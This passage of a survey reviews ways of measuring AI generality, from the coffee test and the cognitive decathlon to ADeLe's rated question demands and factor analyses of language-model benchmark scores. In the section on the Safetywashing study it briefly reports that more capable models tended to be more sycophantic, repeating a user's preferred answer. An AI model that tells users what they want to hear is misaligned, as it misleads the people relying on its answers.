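| Perception | Recognising an unfamiliar coffee machine |
| Planning | Putting the steps of brewing in order |
| Learning | Applying what it practised in other kitchens |
| Memory | Remembering how the householder takes their coffee |
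| Attention | Finding the coffee on a crowded shelf |
| Quantitative skills | Measuring the coffee and water |

Whether to include the remaining four areas depends on the rater. One rater might include modelling of others, for example, because the robot has to guess what the householder will want to know at the door.

A failure is hard to diagnose when one row has this many ticks. Suppose the test needs exactly these ten abilities, each succeeds or fails independently, and any one failure ruins the attempt. A robot whose abilities each work 95% of the time would succeed in about 60% of homes (0.95^10). So would a robot with nine perfect abilities and a planning system that works 60% of the time. The second robot's developers would need to fix only its planning, while the first's would have to improve all ten abilities slightly, but neither team could tell this from the score.

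Looking at a single failed attempt doesn't help much either. For the robot that is 95% reliable at each ability, a failure raises the probability that planning went wrong from 5% to about 12%, and it does the same for each of the other nine abilities.

A success is more informative, because under these assumptions all ten abilities must have worked. But in practice, one ability can often substitute for another. A robot that can't recognise a jar of coffee could ask the householder which jar to use, and its success would then be weak evidence that it sees well.

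Testers can narrow down the cause of a failure by recording where the attempt went wrong. Adams and colleagues took a step toward this by listing five smaller tasks within the coffee test. But even following a gesture to the kitchen requires vision, movement and an understanding of what the gesture means, so a failure on one of the smaller tasks can still have several causes.

In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) criticises tests like this one more broadly. They produce only a pass or a fail, so they can't rank two systems of similar ability or detect small improvements. They also need human judges, which makes them subjective, slow and expensive. He argues that success at one task can't show that a system would adapt to unforeseen environments.

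Adams and colleagues had offered an answer to that last objection, arguing that the coffee test would be extremely hard to cheat because the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore. This prediction about engineering costs could be wrong. If a company could pass by training a robot on thousands of kitchens and nothing else, passing would be much weaker evidence of generality.

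McPherson concludes that batteries of scored tasks like those psychologists use are better on all 12 of his criteria. This seems too generous, because one of his two examples, a set of mathematics problems for primary-school pupils, gives a precise score but leaves most dimensions untested.

### Batteries of smaller tests

A few years before the roadmap appeared, DARPA funded the design of a battery that tested abilities in smaller pieces. It was part of Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), a programme to build agents that could learn and be taught like people. Mueller's 2008 paper *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* describes the battery, which it calls the "cognitive decathlon".

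Mueller wanted a practical version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if nobody can distinguish its conversation from a person's. In his version, the agent would have a body, either as a robot or in a realistic virtual world, and would be compared with a typical two-year-old instead of an adult. At first it would only have to perform as well as the child, but later it would also have to reproduce the main patterns in human performance, such as typical errors.

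Despite its name, the decathlon has roughly 20 tasks, in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual control and learning, knowledge learning, language and concept learning, and simple motor control. Many of the tasks form a series of increasing difficulty. In one task, the agent watches an instructor steer a remote-controlled vehicle by pressing buttons, and can copy the button presses exactly. In the next, it sees only what the vehicle does, and has to work out the instructor's goal and reach it in a similar way. An agent that can do only the first task probably can control the vehicle but has trouble working out the goal or how to reach it.

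Besides the decathlon, Mueller's team designed complex challenge scenarios that required many abilities at once. These were meant to stop developers from assembling a collection of special-purpose programs, while the decathlon's smaller tasks tested the component skills in detail. The combination is sensible because a whole task shows whether the abilities work together, and the smaller tasks help explain a failure.

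In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (2008), Simpson and Twardy turned the battery into a coverage matrix by labelling 23 tasks with the broad abilities from CHC theory that they thought each one measured. They assigned visual processing to 14 of the tasks, and reading and writing, quantitative knowledge and reaction time to none. The two simple motor tasks have no labels because CHC theory doesn't cover movement.

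Simpson and Twardy also counted fluid reasoning and processing speed as gaps, although fluid reasoning appears in two rows and processing speed in four. Both always appear alongside other abilities. For example, they assigned five abilities to a search task in which the agent has to learn where a light is most often hidden. A low score on this task could mean poor vision, slow processing, poor reasoning, or a weakness in short-term or long-term memory.

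They therefore recommended that each task ideally measure a single ability, since a mixed score leads to misdiagnosis. They also wanted at least two quite different tasks for each broad ability, because a single task might measure only a narrow part of it, such as vocabulary rather than acquired knowledge in general.

To fill the gaps, Simpson and Twardy turned to a collection of computerised tests that a company called NTI had developed to assess people for particular jobs. An expert panel had rated every test on 18 cognitive functions, so that software could choose a set of tests to match a job. The collection was still weak on four functions, including language and mathematics. They found candidate tests for three of these but nothing suitable for "problem sensitivity", the ability to notice that something is wrong. For agents that couldn't yet understand much language, they suggested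 a memory test based on experiments in which scrub jays retrieve hidden food.

A test battery can look broad without being broad. Simpson and Twardy cite a 960-line program from 2003 that got average human scores on several IQ tests. It scored its points on arithmetic, logic and patterns, and had no real understanding of language.

Testing abilities separately also makes it easier for a system to pass by using a separate program for each test and a simple switch that chooses between them. Adams and colleagues discussed this "big switch statement" risk and partly answered it by pointing out that many of their competency areas involve learning, so even the specialised programs would have to learn a great deal. Simpson and Twardy suggested switching between two tests at irregular intervals, so that an agent has to remember the demands of one while doing the other. This makes the switch harder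 to build, but it also creates a task that needs several abilities at once. A test that isolates an ability can't also show that the system combines it with others.

In *I-athlon* (2016), Adams, Banavar and Campbell proposed another series of events modelled on the Olympic decathlon. Sam Adams was also the first author of the 2012 roadmap. The three objected that the Turing test rewards deception, depends on subjective judgement and focuses narrowly on language. They wanted a test of rational behaviour that covers several dimensions of intelligence, runs as automatically as possible, is scored objectively and can show gradual progress. These requirements would deal with most of McPherson's practical complaints about single-task tests. They also differ from Mueller's later standard, since under them an agent would presumably gain nothing by reproducing typical human errors.

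### Linking 59 work tasks to 328 benchmarks

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) used expert judgement on a much larger scale to find out which jobs AI research was most likely to affect. Jobs and benchmarks are hard to match directly. "Persuading or influencing people" is a common work task, for example, but no benchmark in common use had that name. So they linked 59 work tasks, drawn from worker surveys and an American database of occupations, to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked those abilities to 328 benchmarks.

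The list of abilities combines categories from CHC theory, research on animal minds, the main areas of AI research, the 2012 roadmap and the I-athlon. It separates two abilities if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This rule suits machines better than correlations between human test scores do, but deciding what is conceivable also requires judgement.

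Six annotators rated each work task. They came from a group of seven researchers in fields including cognitive psychology, computer science, economics and sociology. For each of the 826 combinations of task and ability, each annotator marked the ability only if it was absolutely necessary. As a guide, they were instructed to consider whether *all* instances of the task would require the ability, whoever or whatever performed it. The annotators worked independently, discussed the results, and then rated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds to bring experts closer to agreement. An ability counted as required if at least two of the six annotators had marked it.

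Between the rounds, the average number of abilities per task fell from 6.0 to 5.3, and average consensus rose from 81% to 88%. On this measure, consensus about an ability is 100% if all six annotators agree, 67% if they split five to one, 33% if they split four to two, and zero if they split evenly.

One of the most complicated tasks was "resolving conflicts and negotiating". All six annotators marked communication, emotion and self-control, and social interaction. Five marked comprehension, four marked metacognition, three marked planning and two marked quantitative and logical reasoning. Three other abilities got one mark each, which was too few to count. The average consensus for this row works out at about 74%. The final matrix lists seven abilities as required for this task, including quantitative and logical reasoning, which four of the six annotators had not marked as necessary.

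The 88% figure probably makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that the second-round ratings weren't independent, since the annotators had already discussed them. Many combinations of task and ability are also easy to judge. Nobody thought that writing an email requires navigation, and each unanimous blank like this raises the average.

Tolan and colleagues checked how much the disagreements mattered by shifting the annotators' totals up and down by one standard deviation and recalculating how exposed each of 119 occupations was to AI research. Electrotechnology engineers stayed near the top of the ranking throughout. Hotel and restaurant managers were at about the 12th percentile in the main analysis, but at the 8th with one shift and the 62nd with the other. For some jobs, the result depended heavily on how the annotators distinguished useful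 abilities from necessary ones.

A group of AI specialists linked the 328 benchmarks to the same 14 abilities. The consensus figures above cover only the work tasks. Tolan and colleagues then estimated the research activity around each benchmark by counting how many documents in an archive of AI news and publications mentioned it.

From 2008 to 2018, most activity involved visual processing, attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Little involved navigation. Almost none involved social interaction or metacognition, and Tolan and colleagues suggested that this might be because suitable benchmarks were lacking. Activity was growing fastest in visual processing and in attention and search, so the imbalance was increasing. Metacognition was still on DeepMind's list of gaps in 2026.

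These counts are rough. DRIVE, a small set of photographs of the retina, has a higher activity score than ImageNet (0.050 against 0.029), and the board game Go has the highest score of all, probably because "drive" and "go" are ordinary English words. Such errors inflate some scores, so findings of low activity are more trustworthy than findings of high activity. When Tolan and colleagues repeated the count with Google search data, the two measures correlated at only 0.43, or 0.68 after they removed benchmarks that almost nobody had searched for. Even an accurate count would measure researchers' attention rather than coverage.

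### What became of the plans

DARPA did not fund the later phases of BICA, and Mueller (2010) wrote that it cancelled the programme before his team could put the decathlon into practice. He released many of the tests in PEBL, a software package for psychology experiments. As *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* explains, the tasks suit both people and artificial agents, so they could still provide human baselines. But the programme ended without the comparison between agents and toddlers that Mueller had designed the decathlon for.

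Adams and colleagues ended their 2012 roadmap by asking other researchers to describe the scenarios in more detail, refine the list of competency areas and write the missing tasks. Some benchmarks close to their video-game scenario did appear. Tolan and colleagues list the Arcade Learning Environment, which uses Atari games, and a general video-game competition. They also drew on the roadmap's competency areas and the I-athlon's events to choose their 14 abilities. Later researchers still used expert ratings but applied them to single test questions, which usually require fewer abilities than a whole task like making coffee.

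## Rating single test questions by the abilities they demand

A tick in a coverage matrix records that a task needs an ability, but not how much of it. "2 + 2" and an olympiad proof would both get a tick for quantitative reasoning, although a system that can do the first may fail at the second. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced ticks with levels from 0 to 5 and rated individual questions instead of whole tasks. Its collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. Nature published the study under the same title in 2026, with a long supplement (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) that tests the method further.

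### The scales, applied to one question

Zhou and colleagues started from the 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues had used for work tasks. They kept seven that apply to text and split some of them. Metacognition, for example, became three scales. They added five scales for knowledge, because a system that reasons well can still lack the facts to answer a chemistry question.

Two more scales, atypicality and volume, measure features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong.

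The table shows ratings for an invented four-option multiple-choice question. A ferry is due to leave at 14:10 but leaves at 14:40, and the crossing takes 95 minutes. Ana is waiting at the other port and knows the timetable but hasn't heard about the delay. When does she expect the ferry to arrive? (The answer is 15:45.) The ratings are illustrative and don't come from ADeLe.

| Scale | What it rates | Ferry question |
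|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular items in a mass of information | 1 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 1 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 0 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Knowing which facts help | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Monitoring several lines of thought | 1 |
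| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 1 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and interact | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and so on | 0 |
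| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 1 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic and computing | 1 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, biology and so on | 0 |
| Social sciences | Knowledge of history, psychology, art and so on | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere | 2 |
| Volume | How long a competent person needs | 1 |
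| Unguessability | Chance that a guess fails | 75% |

The rating of 4 for mind modelling follows an example from Zhou and colleagues, who suggest that the Sally-Anne task may be level 4. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it.

That rating is hard to reconcile with what the levels are supposed to mean. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues noticed that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a knowledge question at a given level, and used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales. By that rule, about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question, yet most five-year-olds pass the Sally-Anne task. It is better to treat the levels as a rough ranking within each scale than as estimates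 of how many people could answer.

A follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), tries to tie the levels to real human results. It takes questions that people have already answered and uses a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, given who took the test. The level is the negative logarithm of the estimated success rate. With base 10, a question that one person in 1,000 would get right is at level 3. This makes the levels easy to interpret, but they depend on another estimate by a language model.

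### How well a language model rates questions

People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o do nearly all the rating. For each scale, they gave it the question, a description of every level and three example questions per level. GPT-4o reasoned step by step and then gave a whole-number rating.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five co-authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question where their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took a majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than random ratings would. Researchers usually consider 0.7 acceptable. Agreement among the co-authors averaged 0.83 before discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged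 0.86.

These figures are good but leave room for error. Two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score about 0.83 under the index's standard formula, so GPT-4o could often be off by a level and still reach its average. The human raters were also project insiders, and people unfamiliar with the project might have agreed less.

Larger errors were rare. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated some questions at least two levels above the human rating, but none at least two levels below it. For a question about the results of fertilisation, people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4, presumably because it counted biology as medicine. Errors like this can make models look more able than they are, because a model that correctly answers an overrated question gets credit for answering a harder one.

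GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, and its results were the easiest to predict from the ratings. This is probably not because GPT-4o rated questions by whether it could answer them itself, since it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating.

### Benchmarks that don't match their names

The *demand profile* of a benchmark shows how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale. A good test of logical reasoning would have questions at many levels of that scale and low ratings on the others. If the levels are bunched together, the test can't distinguish between systems that are all above or all below them. If the questions also rate high on other scales, a system may fail them for reasons unrelated to logic.

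Many of the 20 benchmarks have one of these problems. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also requires considerable ability on almost every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. LiveBench's reasoning section is meant to test logical and spatial reasoning but similarly requires other abilities. TimeQA and TimeDial, two tests of reasoning about time, have uniformly low demands and cover only a narrow range of difficulty. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, covers a wide range of difficulty but mixes many abilities.

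The supplement applies the same ratings to 12 "reasoning" benchmarks, which researchers have cited as evidence both that language models can reason and that they can't. Most questions in MATH500, a popular set of competition problems, are at levels 2 to 3 for reasoning. In OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, most questions in the easy half are rated around 3 for reasoning, and many more in the hard half are rated 4. One 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores close to the maximum on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but 61.8% on OlymMATH's easy half and 13.3% on its hard half. So the conflicting claims may come from measuring the same ability at different levels.

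Harder questions don't always need more reasoning, however. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one set of problems with numerical answers and another that asks for proofs. The two sets have similar reasoning ratings, but the proofs demand much more verbal expression and use a different grading method. A system could therefore do worse on the proofs because it writes badly, though Zhou and colleagues report that RIMO's makers treated the lower proof scores purely as a weakness in mathematical reasoning.

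*KLEAR* (2026), a separate project, found that three Korean benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. It rates 7,340 of their questions on two four-level scales, one for the knowledge a question requires and one for the difficulty of applying that knowledge to a case. About 62% of the questions require specialised professional knowledge, but in 61% the answer is the fact or rule itself, so there is nothing to apply. A coverage matrix that lists these benchmarks as testing "applying knowledge" would therefore be correct for only a minority of their questions.

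### From success rates to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on the ADeLe questions, from the small, old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. They measured the model's ability as the area under this curve, which is close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time if it almost always answers the easiest questions correctly. The model's 18 ability scores form its *ability profile*.

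For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, which means it has about an even chance of correctly answering a question at that level. It answered 62% of the science questions behind this figure correctly. If testers repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Ability therefore depends much less than a percentage score on how many hard questions a benchmark includes.

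Most questions need several abilities at once, so Zhou and colleagues count a question towards a scale only if none of its other 17 ratings is higher. The ferry question, with its 4 for mind modelling, would count towards that scale alone. If the rater had given mind modelling a 2 instead, the question would count towards three scales at level 2 (mind modelling, identifying relevant information and atypicality), and a correct answer would be much less impressive.

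This rule reduces the mixing of abilities but can't remove it. A question rated 5 for chemistry knowledge and 5 for logic counts towards both scales, so a model that is strong in chemistry but weak in logic would lose marks on both. According to the supplement, the results depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection, so an ability in the profile isn't quite a property of the model alone. Unlike scores from item response theory, however, it doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

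Estimates of ability above 5 depend on an assumption because the collection has no questions rated that high. Zhou and colleagues added an imaginary point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half the total weight when fitting the curve. The best models' estimated abilities at the top of the scale partly reflect this choice.

The profiles show differences that an average score would miss. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. In both model families where Zhou and colleagues could compare sizes, the largest model had only slightly stronger abilities than the second-largest.

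Testers can save work by removing questions whose ratings closely resemble those of others. Doing so left 6,179 questions and barely changed the resulting profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings of this kind to choose small subsets of other benchmarks.

### Predicting success on unseen questions

An ability profile is more useful if it helps predict how a model will do on a question it hasn't seen. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

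The supplement turns this comparison into a formula. For each scale, it subtracts the demand from the ability and converts the difference into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand)). In the example, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their average is 67%, which would wrongly suggest success. A geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Even that seems too high if the question can't be answered without the second ability. The formula's probabilities were also often inaccurate in practice.

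Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for each language model. Each forest uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the language model will answer correctly. The researchers compared this method with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model that they fine-tuned on the full text. The supplement also compares it with two simpler predictors, one using a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o and the other using only the three numbers for atypicality, volume and unguessability.

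The table shows how well each method separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. Figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
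|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings did as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Training with the ratings took four seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model needed 300 hours on a graphics chip. On new benchmarks, the probabilities based on the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

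The detailed ratings have a much smaller advantage over a single difficulty rating on new benchmarks, at 0.75 against 0.70, and the single rating did slightly better for two of the distilled reasoning models. Predicting success on new benchmarks is the most demanding test of the method, because someone deciding whether to use a model usually has a kind of question that no benchmark contains. The detailed ratings can still suggest why a model will fail, but most of their ability to predict success on a new benchmark seems to come from measuring roughly how hard each question is.

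Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature study, puts prediction accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks. On new benchmarks, it was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1.

### Missing questions and missing scales

Zhou and colleagues used only text questions with answers that a language model could grade, and excluded tasks that needed long answers or had several valid ones. Most of the 16,108 questions are at level 0 for spatial reasoning and for mind modelling. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about their finding that reasoning models are better at understanding other minds, which rests on only about 300 questions. Few questions are at level 5, where the best models in the study, all from early 2025 or before,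 already succeeded fairly often. Testing stronger models would require harder questions and higher levels.

If an ability has no scale, the profile can't even show that it is missing. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they considered them uninformative about machines, although these two dimensions make up 20% of the AGI Score. They also have no scale for planning or for retaining new information over time. The scales don't cover propensities either, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out to measure.

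Many different lists of scales could probably predict success about equally well, so good predictions don't show that these scales are the right ones. When Zhou and colleagues used only six of the 19 numbers, the AUROC on new benchmarks was still 0.74. The most useful numbers also differed between families of models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful for predicting the Llama models' success but wasn't among the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. Finding out which abilities are separate in language models requires other evidence.

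## Dimensions found in the scores themselves

Researchers can also derive the dimensions from benchmark scores instead of choosing them in advance. They run factor analysis on many models' scores, as psychologists did with people's test scores to build CHC theory, and see how many factors emerge. By 2023 there were enough language models to try this. Most studies since then have found one general factor that explains half or more of the differences between models. This finding challenges the use of a coverage matrix, because a single number might replace a long list of dimensions.

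### From correlations to factors

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The table shows the correlations between four of the tests: GSM8K's word problems, mathematics questions (statistics, algebra and econometrics), questions about passages on US history, and questions about health.

| | Word problems | Mathematics | Health | US history |
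|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.95 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1 |

Suppose the first three tests share a single factor. Each correlation is then the product of the two tests' loadings, so the three correlations determine the three loadings. For word problems, the squared loading is 0.80 × 0.75 / 0.86, or about 0.70, so the loading is 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.96 for mathematics and 0.90 for health.

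A loading of about 0.81 for US history fits its correlations with word problems and mathematics. Multiplying that by health's loading of 0.90 predicts a correlation of about 0.73 between history and health, but the actual correlation is 0.95. The history and health tests must share something that the word problem and mathematics tests lack. Ilić and Gignac found the same pattern across all 12 tests and interpreted the shared element as a mixture of knowledge and reading.

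The four squared loadings average about 0.77, so the general factor explains about 77% of the variance in these scores. One factor can therefore explain most of the variance even when the correlations show clear signs of a second.

Several studies use a related method, principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance between models, and it serves in place of the general factor. This component tends to explain a higher percentage of the variance than the general factor does in factor analysis, because principal component analysis doesn't exclude the variance specific to each test.

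### The first studies, 2023 to 2024

The earliest results come from models that developers have long since replaced. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from the HELM collection. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. Ryan Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's framework.

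The three factors responded differently to training. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This training seems to help one ability and harm another, which a single general factor would hide.

The sample was too small to support firm conclusions, however. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second method, designed for small samples, did produce similar groups of tasks. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT had reasoning scores above 3, while no other model scored much above 1, so the reasoning factor may largely reflect whatever set those two models apart.

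Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, starting with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and removing near-duplicates until 591 remained. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. They had expected to find four abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor, but a statistical model with that structure produced impossible values. They then tried other structures until one fitted, with a general factor that explained 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

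Their tests were also similar to one another. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accepted that this may have inflated the general factor, so they declined to call it artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

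In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the general factor to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. Their capabilities score was the first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and it explained 71% of the variance among the models. They then compared safety benchmark results with this score and with the computing power developers had used in training.

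Many safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, correlated at 0.81 with the capabilities score and 0.83 with training compute. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated at 0.82 with both. Some other properties did not improve with capability. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (the capabilities score correlated at −0.67 with resistance to sycophancy).

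Calibration is the most relevant case for coverage because DeepMind's list places it under metacognition. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration error correlated at 0.20 with accuracy across chat models. Another common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 because it combines calibration with how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who tested metacognition with the Brier score would probably conclude that metacognition was part of the general factor.

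### What later studies found

More recent studies confirm a strong general factor in scores on the usual benchmarks, but disagree about what underlies it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, which mostly measure the same thing, and argues for tests of more basic cognitive abilities.

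Shared ancestry could produce such a factor. Developers often adapt new models from an existing base model, and a good base model raises the scores of all its descendants on every test. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) controlled for shared ancestry in data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. They found three causally linked factors. General problem solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

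If this order is right, training that improves instruction following should also improve mathematics, but mathematics training would not necessarily make a model better at following instructions. However, six benchmarks can't reveal many factors, and the causal order depends on assuming linear relationships.

Progress over time could also produce a general factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer then removed the variance that release date could predict, which was 47% to 72% depending on the benchmark. The first component still explained 77% of what remained. In this small sample, then, progress over time does not fully explain the general factor.

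Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the share of variance it explains fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later figure comes from only four models. With so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated, so the decline is only suggestive.

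After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between specialised abilities, because the arithmetic alone would produce an average close to that. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to almost zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

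MATH and GPQA Diamond, which contain hard mathematics and science questions, still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval (0.53). These correlations suggest at least one more dimension, which roughly separates difficult reasoning from routine execution.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to express general capability as one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks saturate and testers stop using them, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. The ECI can still compare them if a third model has taken both tests, because the third model's scores show how much harder one test is than the other. A chain of such overlaps can place all the models on one scale. In mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

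Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

For example, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above both, has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ECI on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

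Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an average estimate and a 90% range. In theory, ten points mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the equation and isn't an independent finding about intelligence.

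The index is a good summary of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to correlate with one another, because almost any test would rank models from 2019 below those from 2025.

To see what the index misses, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind an earlier version of it, which used 39 benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights for all the benchmarks the article lists. The second component was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

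Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest, and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and act as agents, so the component may reflect one company's priorities as much as a natural division between abilities. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

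### Whether one number is enough

If a single general score predicts how a model will do on almost any benchmark, testing more dimensions is expensive and adds little information, so researchers could run just a few good benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues drew a milder conclusion, suggesting that a small number of tasks for each of their three factors could replace dozens.

The share of variance that the general factor explains depends heavily on which tests are in the pool:

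| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tests | Variance explained by the general factor or first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

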